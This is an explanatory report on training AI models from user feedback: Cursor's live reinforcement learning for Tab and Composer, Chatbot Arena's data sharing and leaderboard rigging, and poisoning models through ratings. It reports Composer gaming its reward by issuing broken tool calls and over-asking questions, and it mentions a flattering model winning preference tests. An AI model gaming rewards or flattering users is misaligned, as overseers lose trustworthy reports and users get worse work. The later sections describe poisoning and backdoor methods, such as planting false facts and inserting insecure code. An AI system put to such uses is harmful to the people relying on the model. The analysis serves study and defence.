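The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would have accepted about 303 of the 790 that the new model made in the same situations, and rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. The reward was meant to achieve this, but the figures don't show whether anyone finished their work sooner.

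### Why the method needs frequent releases

Tab's training uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. In the notation used above for language models, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the state of the programmer's code, $y$ is what Tab does (make a particular suggestion or none), and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. $J$ is the average reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights $\theta$ that raises a quantity fastest. Each acceptance adjusts the weights to make that suggestion more likely, and each rejection adjusts them to make it less likely. The method needs no reward model because the programmer's response determines the reward.

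The average must be taken over the current model's actions. Suppose Tab completes a line in style A 90% of the time and style B 10%, and training then reverses those shares. The old records still contain nine As for every B, so they include few responses to the style Tab now usually shows. Engineers can reweight old records to correct for this, but the estimates become noisier as the new version of the model diverges from the old one.

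Cursor therefore gives the new version to users and collects fresh, on-policy data. At the time of the Tab post, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's engineers say most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or paid raters' labels and release a new model every few months. OpenAI and Meta released a version to everyone only after people had judged it good enough, whereas Cursor releases new versions of Tab as part of training.

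When Tab shows no suggestion, the programmer has nothing to accept or reject, so the method gets no feedback. If the model makes too few suggestions in some situation, feedback can reveal this only if the model still occasionally makes one there, so the training depends on some randomness in the model's behaviour.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor extended its method from Tab to Composer. The editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs automatic tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the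 new version hasn't become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the version through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor uses live data because a person is harder to simulate than a computer. Developers usually train coding agents in artificial environments that reproduce files, commands and tests quite faithfully, but not a programmer who gives vague instructions and changes them halfway through. The reward from real users is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, and any one programmer has very little influence on it.

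User feedback is only part of how Cursor trains these models. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Composer 2.5 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated setting, with rewards for success, brevity and elegance.

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of live training on an earlier version, Composer 1.5:

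| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. For example, if 20% of requests drew a dissatisfied reply before, about 19.4% would afterwards. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't say whether lasting edits and dissatisfied replies were part of the reward. If they were, the test measured success by the same standard as the training, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's test of its flattering model. The shorter delay may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

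### Two loopholes in the reward

In Tab's example, showing no suggestion earns zero, which trains the model to hold back. Composer's reward twice gave the model a similar way to avoid a penalty, which Cursor did not want.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor discarded training examples with invalid calls, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. On a hypothetical task where it succeeds 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt receives −0.6 on average. A broken call receives no penalty because the example never reaches the training set. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and broken calls become more likely because the probabilities have to add up to one. This mechanism doesn't require intention, although Jackson and colleagues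 describe the calls as deliberate. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they haven't published the new formula. Meta had the opposite problem because its users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a useful question. How often a model asks questions can depend on a detail of the reward rather than on how many questions people want.

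### How far real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects responses and turns them into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want to finish their work and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect becomes "a bug report".

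Cursor's own examples support only part of this argument. People who received a broken call or a needless question were presumably annoyed, but this didn't affect the reward, because Cursor had discarded the broken calls and didn't penalize the questions. Engineers noticed the falling edit rate by watching a statistic. A simulation might even have dealt with the questions better, since an agent that asks a question instead of writing code would normally fail an automatic test.

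The engineers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, then raising it produces a better model by definition. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering model. Programmers are harder to please with an empty answer, because code that crashes immediately is useless to them. Cursor's argument is strong for faults of this kind, but much weaker for those that users don't notice or notice too late.

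### Defects that pass unnoticed

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a missing security check or a rare miscalculation can go unnoticed for months. During that time, the edit stays in the code and appears successful.

Suppose that Composer can complete a task with a long, careful edit or a short one. Programmers accept the careful edit 70% of the time. They accept the short one 75% of the time because it is easier to read, but one in ten of the accepted short edits hides a serious defect. If programmers catch half of these defects within the hour and remove the code, they still keep about 71% of the short edits, so a reward for lasting edits favours the short version. The careful version would earn more reward only if programmers caught more than two thirds of the defects within the hour. These numbers are invented, and Cursor's published results include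 no measure of defects that programmers found later.

Agents that do more work at once may make this worse. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a version of the product in which agents work in parallel, and calls verification the biggest bottleneck. A programmer with more code to check is likely to accept more of it unread. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. How clear that feedback is will depend on whether the user inspects the result or only checks that it seems to work.

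Cursor accepts little liability when a user mistakenly accepts a suggestion. Under its *Terms of Service*, users are responsible for evaluating suggestions and bear all the risk of relying on them, including when they let the software run code without review. To the extent the law allows, the terms limit Cursor's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater.

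### What a five-hour cycle leaves time to check

Meta typically tested a new character model on users for a week. In the same time, Cursor could release 33 versions of Composer. OpenAI's expert testers tried models by hand, but nobody could do that for every version of Composer, so Cursor has to rely mostly on automatic tests.

Such tests can cover more than whether code runs. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes results from FrontierCode, which grades AI-written changes against criteria set by open-source maintainers. The criteria include style, whether the change stays within its task, and whether it breaks anything that worked before. A test like this could catch some defects that hurried users accept, but it would miss faults that no criterion covers.

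Gradual decline is harder to catch than a sudden failure. If a test compared each version only with the one before it and tolerated a 0.5% drop in some quality, 33 releases could reduce that quality by 15% without any of them failing the test. Comparing each new version with one from several weeks earlier would reveal the decline. Cursor could also have people inspect a sample of older edits, including some that users had accepted and never touched again. This review would take longer than five hours, but it wouldn't have to delay every release.

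Fast releases also let Cursor keep each update small and correct a fault the same day. But users can't easily tell which version they have, and Cursor's terms let it modify the service without notice. Fast releases also leave less time to spot anyone who deliberately accepts bad code to distort the training.

### The sale to SpaceX

In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, said it had obtained the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to work together. SpaceX already owned xAI, the developer of Grok. xAI was called SpaceXAI by July and, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026), SpaceXSI by October. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor, as WTOP reported in *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), and Cursor (2026) announced the completed sale on 14 August. By the end of November the product had been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports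 in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. SpaceXAI had already used that name for its own coding agent.

SpaceXAI was using data from Cursor before SpaceX owned the company. On 8 July, it released Grok 4.5, which it described as trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* discloses that the model received additional training on anonymised "Cursor workflow data". Grok 4.6, released two days before the sale closed, also received such training, but its disclosure doesn't specify what the data contained or which users it came from. SpaceXAI may have trained Grok to imitate the recorded work instead of rewarding it for accepted edits, so the additional training isn't evidence that Grok was part of Composer's five-hour cycle.

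Programmers' work in Cursor helped to train Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI also offers to other developers and through add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Cursor and SpaceXAI have since jointly trained Grok 4.7 on a larger base model. Cursor's new owner can decide which models learn from programmers' choices, how much an acceptance counts and what a version must achieve before release.

The closer relationship also caused concern inside Cursor. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that a potential problem was discovered in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX's AI unit. An investigation alone does not prove that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

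The sale brought access to far more computing power, and Cursor promises users better models at lower cost. Users had no say in who would run the feedback system next, though the change of owner won't necessarily make it worse.

### What users can still refuse

Cursor promises in its terms that it will not train models on users' code, prompts or suggestions, or let anyone else do so, unless the user has explicitly agreed. In practice, this depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor doesn't train on the user's data when the setting is on, but when it is off, the company may use code, prompts and editor actions "to improve our AI features and train our models". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found the same wording in the version dated 3 September 2026, after the sale.

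The phrase "our models" can now cover more, although the wording hasn't changed. When Cursor was independent, the phrase most naturally meant models such as Tab and Composer. Now that Cursor is part of SpaceX, it could read the phrase to include Grok. Someone who turned off Privacy Mode to improve an autocomplete tool may not have expected this, and the terms don't require Cursor to ask again after a sale. The terms also let Cursor transfer its rights over users' content without notice or consent. Cursor can change the terms by posting a new version, which users accept by continuing to use the product.

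Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Much of the training data therefore probably comes from individuals and from teams that have changed the setting, and their habits may differ from those of programmers at large companies. People who refuse training may still influence releases, because the terms separately allow Cursor to use "usage data" (logs of how people use the service, without the content itself) to improve the product. A record that someone accepted an edit is of little use for training without the code and the suggestion, but Cursor could still use it in an A/B test.

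The data rules also changed while the sale was pending. Until July, Cursor stated that it might share prompts and limited usage data with the makers of models a user selected, unless the user had opened the account before 15 October 2025. The July revision removed both the statement and the exception (ConductAtlas, 2026) and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose data policies users should consult. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor. A few days after the sale, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paid plans without publishing data terms for it.

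OpenAI, which supplied models to Cursor, had negotiated better protection than users had. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed hands. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would cancel because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It proposed to end access on 12 November and withheld future models. By 3 December it had reversed the decision under a new deal with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Under the standard terms, programmers whose choices had trained Composer had no equivalent right to OpenAI's. They could turn on Privacy Mode or leave, but neither would remove what the models had already learned from them.

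## Chatbot Arena: public votes and who receives them

Programmers who use Cursor help to train models for one company and its owner, whereas votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, can reach many competing providers. The site's operator decides what each provider receives. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023. They later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, and turned it into a company that earns money from the developers whose models it ranks.

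### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two models without seeing their names. Anyone undecided can continue the conversation before voting. The visitor then votes for the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. The site doesn't pay voters but gives them free access to leading models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the first nine months. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive and a co-founder, put the total at more than 82 million by the summer of 2026.

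Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies most reward models, but it gives each AI model a single score instead of scoring individual answers. On its scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead only 52.4%. Because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, Arena gives less weight to each vote on a frequently shown pair.

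A high score shows that visitors to the site like a model's answers to the questions they ask. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with experts' judgements, so visitors apparently take some care. But the visitors are not representative of AI users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards software developers and people who like puzzles. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A limit of 12,000 characters per prompt kept out long documents. In the early data, conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most voters were judging a first answer.

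### How a vote can change a model

Providers can train on what visitors write. Arena sends each prompt to the companies running the compared models, so a company that serves its own model sees every prompt the model answers, but not the votes. Arena has shared votes separately. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a company testing an unreleased model could receive up to 20% of the votes on it. Companies could also request conversations that included their models' answers. A company can use a vote and the two answers it compares as a preference label to train a reward model or run DPO.

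Providers can also use the votes to decide which version to release. They enter unreleased versions under codenames, receive the scores privately and can withdraw a version at any time. OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit" and Google tested an image model as "Nano Banana", according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Arena's *FAQ* presents this testing as a benefit to visitors, whose judgements can influence "which models move forward".

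The version of a model that people vote for in Chatbot Arena isn't always the one released to the public. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, but people who tried the released model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this was likely because Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

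### Which companies received the most data

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They estimated each provider's share of the data from how often its models appeared. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, together had 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%.

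The number of models explains part of this. If the other 119 models in the study were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received 0.52% of the data and the average open-weight model 0.36%, a much smaller gap than the one between the totals. But a company can pool the data all its models receive, so the totals matter more for training.

Arena's own choices also contributed to the uneven distribution of votes. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of them. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, including 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones. Its official list of retired models contained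 only 47.

Companies collect still more data by testing private versions of their models. Eight of the study's thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company. When Cohere went from testing one private version to testing three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Counting appearances probably understates the inequality. If another company hosts an open-weight model, the host sees the prompts, and the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations and votes involving the model.

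Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of an open model. The researchers' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Cohere competes on the site, and the researchers disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than proprietary ones. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the study's figures, but Arena's own statistics nearly match them on the share of open models. The researchers and Arena mainly disagree about whether the differences are unfair.

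### What the data is worth in training

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each on about 166,000 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena comparisons rather than from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

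| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate more than doubled, and the model matched Llama. This is good evidence that Arena conversations help a model with the kind of prompt Arena visitors write. The researchers did not try to tune the training, so a company with more data and experience could gain more.

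The experiment provides much less evidence about general quality. MMLU scores barely moved, so the extra Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable, but it did little harm either. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether answers to ordinary requests outside the Arena became clearer or more useful. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it tested the value of Arena's conversations, not what a company could gain by using the votes as a reward.

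Arena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% improvement on the live site. But Arena's own team published ArenaHard, and developers widely use it to predict how a model will do on the site. Its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes, though this was measured across different models and may be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

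Visitors also submit some of the same prompts from month to month, which makes old data useful for predicting new questions. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Some of these are stock puzzles, such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

Arena's organisers consider it good if companies use the data to suit millions of people's preferences. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposes giving everyone all the data. This would remove the unequal access, but every provider could then train its models to suit Arena's visitors. He argues that people would then have to ask whether they care who ranks first.

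### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main site. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could enter several versions. Arena replied that any provider could do so if the site had capacity, and that its rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, did describe previews of unreleased models in its policy from that date. But Arena's reply also promised to "explicitly state" in future that companies may test several versions, so the earlier wording was evidently unclear.

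A company that enters many versions and keeps the one with the highest score benefits partly from luck. Suppose that the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$ points and that the limited number of votes adds a random error of $\varepsilon$ points to each. If both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer among $N$ versions leads the average version by about

$$c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

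points, where $c_N$ grows slowly with $N$ and is about 2.0 for 27 versions. A fraction $\varepsilon^2/(\tau^2+\varepsilon^2)$ of that lead is luck and disappears once new people vote. With 3,000 votes per version, $\varepsilon$ is roughly 6.3 points.

| True spread between versions | Lead of the top scorer | Part due to luck | Part that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 points | 24 | 7 | 17 |
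| 20 points | 42 | 4 | 38 |

The researchers' simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points. Arena pointed out that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the boost shrinks as new votes arrive. The first row of the table, where all versions are equally good, is consistent with that estimate, so Arena has the better argument about the effect of luck.

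The researchers' live test doesn't settle the matter. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so this difference is noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and even their margins of error overlapped slightly.

The lasting part of the lead matters more for how votes shape models. A company with 27 entries can find the version that Arena's visitors like best, which a competitor with one entry cannot do. Arena sees this as the purpose of a benchmark because it "helps providers identify their best models". This assumes that visitors' tastes match what other users need. The assumption can fail, as when an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users won a preference test before release.

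Willison, a software developer, objects that Arena publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Scores for the other versions would show how reliably each company makes good models, and leaving them out encourages companies to keep testing versions until one does well.

### Rigging the ranking

A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, so a provider has reason to cheat. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far someone could raise a model's rank. They added votes or copies of models to a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, then recalculated the ranking. For ethical reasons, they did not manipulate the live site.

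In strategic voting, a manipulator votes for the favoured model whenever it appears. When two other models are compared, they vote for the worse one, which lowers the scores of the favoured model's stronger rivals. To do this, the manipulator must recognise models from their answers. The researchers identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision by checking which model assigned the text the highest probability. For proprietary models, they compared the text with a fresh answer from each candidate and were right 40% to 50% of the time.

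Strategic nomination involves entering copies of an unrelated model. It works because Bradley-Terry scores, like a Borda count, depend on a model's results against every other model. Suppose voters prefer B to A by 55% to 45%, while A beats a weak model C 80% of the time and B beats it 75% of the time. If the site shows all pairs equally often, B ranks first, with an average win rate of 65% to A's 62.5%. Adding two copies of C raises A's average to 71.25% but B's only to 70%, so A ranks first even though voters still prefer B to A by the same margin.

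In strategic prompting, a manipulator can raise a favoured model's ranking by asking only the kind of question it answers well, then voting honestly for the better answer. Fleisig and colleagues raised one of Reka's models from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian.

| Method | Limit in the simulation | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, calculating the best vote each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
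| Voting by the simple rule above | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Prompts in a favourable language | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies and prompts together | Both limits | 45 places |

The rise of 45 places is an extreme case, since only nine models moved up more than ten places under the combined attack, compared with 23 under calculated votes alone. Fewer than 2,000 votes were often enough to move a model up two or three places.

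Arena's main text leaderboard is harder to rig because it has more than 5 million votes. The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total, so moving a model those two or three places would take around 100,000 votes there. As of May 2025, the site limited daily votes from each internet address, blocked bots and looked for unusual voting patterns. Its code and search leaderboards are about the size of the simulated one, so they are easier to rig. The simulation's main voting results depend on the attacker always recognising the models, which would be difficult in practice.

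Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in and limiting how many comparisons they can skip. To limit the effect of copies, they tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest possible rise in rank from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average, from 2.74 to 2.81.

Defending against strategic prompting partly means deciding whose votes should count. A thousand Hungarians asking ordinary questions in Hungarian would move the ranking just as a manipulator would. The researchers propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that no language or subject dominates just because many of its speakers or fans vote. Arena would then have to decide what counts as a group. If providers also train on rigged votes, those votes could damage the models as well as the ranking.

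### Arena as a company

Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, incorporated the project in April 2025 with computer science professor Ion Stoica. When the founders announced the incorporation of LMArena, they had not fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. The company's legal name is now Arena Intelligence, Inc., according to its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026).

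In September 2025 Arena began selling developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, based on visitors' feedback. By June 2026 sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, though customers pay for what they use and have not committed to continuing, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors put in another $200 million, valuing the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

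Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as rating firms such as Scale AI and Mercor. Arena's voters do comparable work in return for free use of the models.

The company therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a press release from January 2026, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that use the company's evaluations to improve their models. In a funding announcement quoted by IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena nevertheless presents itself as the neutral third party that the world needs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether payments affect the rankings, because its data end five months before the paid service began.

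Alongside the October funding, Arena also introduced rankings of how models behave. They measure whether a model takes actions that nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. A user who casts a quick vote could easily miss these faults. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first list, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

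### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025. Arena's current policy, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), adopts one in full.

| Recommendation | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | Scores go privately to the provider |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number; all providers may test several, if the system has capacity |
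| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, but more for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also now labels a score preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 it did so only if more than ten versions had been in testing at once. A provider that wants an early place on the leaderboard must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This rule would have applied to an entry like Meta's Maverick if Meta had sought a score before release.

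Arena guarantees only that every comparison includes at least one public model and that at least 20% of comparisons involve public models alone, so up to 80% could still include an unreleased version. Voters never learn how most of these versions performed, and the provider can release whichever it likes, which makes the voting less like the democracy Angelopoulos compares it to.

The rules on data have become vaguer. In May 2025 Arena promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the names of the models. The 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction" of the data. It also drops the 20% limit on votes shared with companies that test unreleased models. Under the policy, Arena gives these companies conversation data to help them improve. Arena removes personal information before sharing the data.

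Paying customers can get more data. LMArena advertised "representative samples of feedback data" as part of its paid service, so that buyers could check its analyses. If Arena released all its data, as Dominguez-Olmedo proposed, it would give away something it now sells.

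## Experiments and theory on users who try to steer the model

Someone who wants to change a model itself, and not just its rank on Chatbot Arena, can try feedback poisoning, which means giving misleading ratings so that a model trained on them changes in a way the attacker has chosen. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and mathematical proofs, and the experiments mostly use small models.

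### Planting a false fact with ratings

In a study from 2025, revised in 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described how an ordinary user with no access to the training data could poison a model by rating its answers. Users can rate only what the model writes, and it rarely writes the falsehood an attacker wants to spread, but a user can ask it for almost any statement. The attacker prompts the model so that it produces the false statement some of the time and a normal answer the rest of the time, then rates the false statement up or the normal answer down. If the provider trains on these ratings, the model may also favor the false statement in conversations where nobody asked for it.

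The researchers tested this mainly on an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers using KTO, which needs only a good or bad rating for each answer. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and a public dataset stood in for ordinary users' ratings. One of the false claims described an invented animal as real. In a test with two options, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's requests also included the target question, the figure after the attack was 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a provider would not have noticed the attack from that test.

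A model with no opinion would choose the false claim half the time, so a rate of 51% means that the model no longer tended to reject the claim after the attack, but didn't clearly favour it either. Even 65% indicates a fairly weak belief.

| Target and training method | Choosing between options | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | from 5% to 51% or 65% | little change |
| False financial news, KTO | from 34% to 80.7% | little change |
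| Insecure code, KTO | rose to 53% | 60% of solutions |
| Invented animal, DPO | 11% | 5% |

The last column matters more because people normally ask a chatbot questions without offering it two answers. When the model answered freely about the animal or the financial news, it still gave the answers it had learned in pretraining, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a provider's feedback.

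The result for code is more worrying. After 200 poisoned examples, the model left a standard security check out of 60% of its solutions. It could already write the code both with and without the check, and the researchers suggest that shifting a model between behaviors it has already learned is easier than teaching it a new fact. If programmers kept the flawed code, a reward like Cursor's would reinforce it.

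The MIT researchers call the effect under DPO comparable to that under KTO, but 11% under DPO is far below 65% under KTO. They tried only one DPO setting, so the difference may not be general. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) provide some theoretical support for it in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, which calculates how many false preferences an attacker needs to impose a chosen behaviour. Their results suggest that DPO tends to keep a poisoned model closer to its starting point when the attacker's target is far away, but they compared DPO with RLHF, not KTO. The attacker they model is also much stronger than a user with a thumbs button, since it knows the whole training set-up and can construct any pair of answers.

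### Whether honest ratings dilute the attack

In the MIT experiments, a small number of malicious ratings influenced the model even when mixed with many more honest ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in larger experiments. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, raising the number of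 clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. But their attacker writes the training text, which a user who only rates answers cannot do. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoors, and the team did not test whether they would survive a developer's usual safety training.

Dilution works only if honest users have rated something similar. Suppose that 10,000 people have compared two answers and 73% prefer $A$. An attacker who adds 100 votes for $B$ lowers the share for $A$ only to 72.3%. But if nobody else has rated an answer about the invented animal, the attacker's 100 ratings are the only evidence on the subject. The MIT researchers similarly suggest that clean feedback mostly concerns other things and so cannot cancel the poisoned examples.

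Closely divided questions are also vulnerable. If 5,100 people prefer $A$ and 4,900 prefer $B$, adding 300 votes for $B$ cuts $A$'s share of the model's answers from 60% to 45%, by the earlier calculation with $\beta$ at 0.1.

One theoretical result is more reassuring than the experiments. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) summarises the work of Nika and colleagues as showing that an attacker may need to add a large set of false preferences to mislead RLHF. Their attacker wants to control the model's whole behaviour, including matters on which honest raters have already given plenty of evidence. Planting one obscure claim is a much smaller task, which helps to reconcile this result with the experiments.

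### What an attacker would face at a large provider

The MIT researchers built their own feedback logs and trained directly on them. A large provider would first sample and filter the conversations, and might then use the ratings only to train a reward model or choose examples. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test, and say they have contacted major providers.

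Sampling alone makes the attack much more work. If a provider trains on a random share $s$ of its rated answers, an attacker must submit about $100/s$ ratings to get 100 into training. The rates below are invented, and the last column assumes that the provider considers at most 50 ratings from any one account.

| Share of ratings sampled | Ratings the attacker must submit | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
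| 10% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 2,000 |

These are averages. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of getting 100 ratings through would have to submit about 11,800.

A limit per user works only if it is strict and accounts are hard to create. If customers had been able to rate answers, OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT would not have stopped one customer from supplying 100 poisoned examples. With a limit of five examples per user in the final training set, an attacker would have needed at least 20 accounts to supply the same number. A provider can make such accounts harder to create by counting only ratings from paying or verified users, but this also excludes many honest people.

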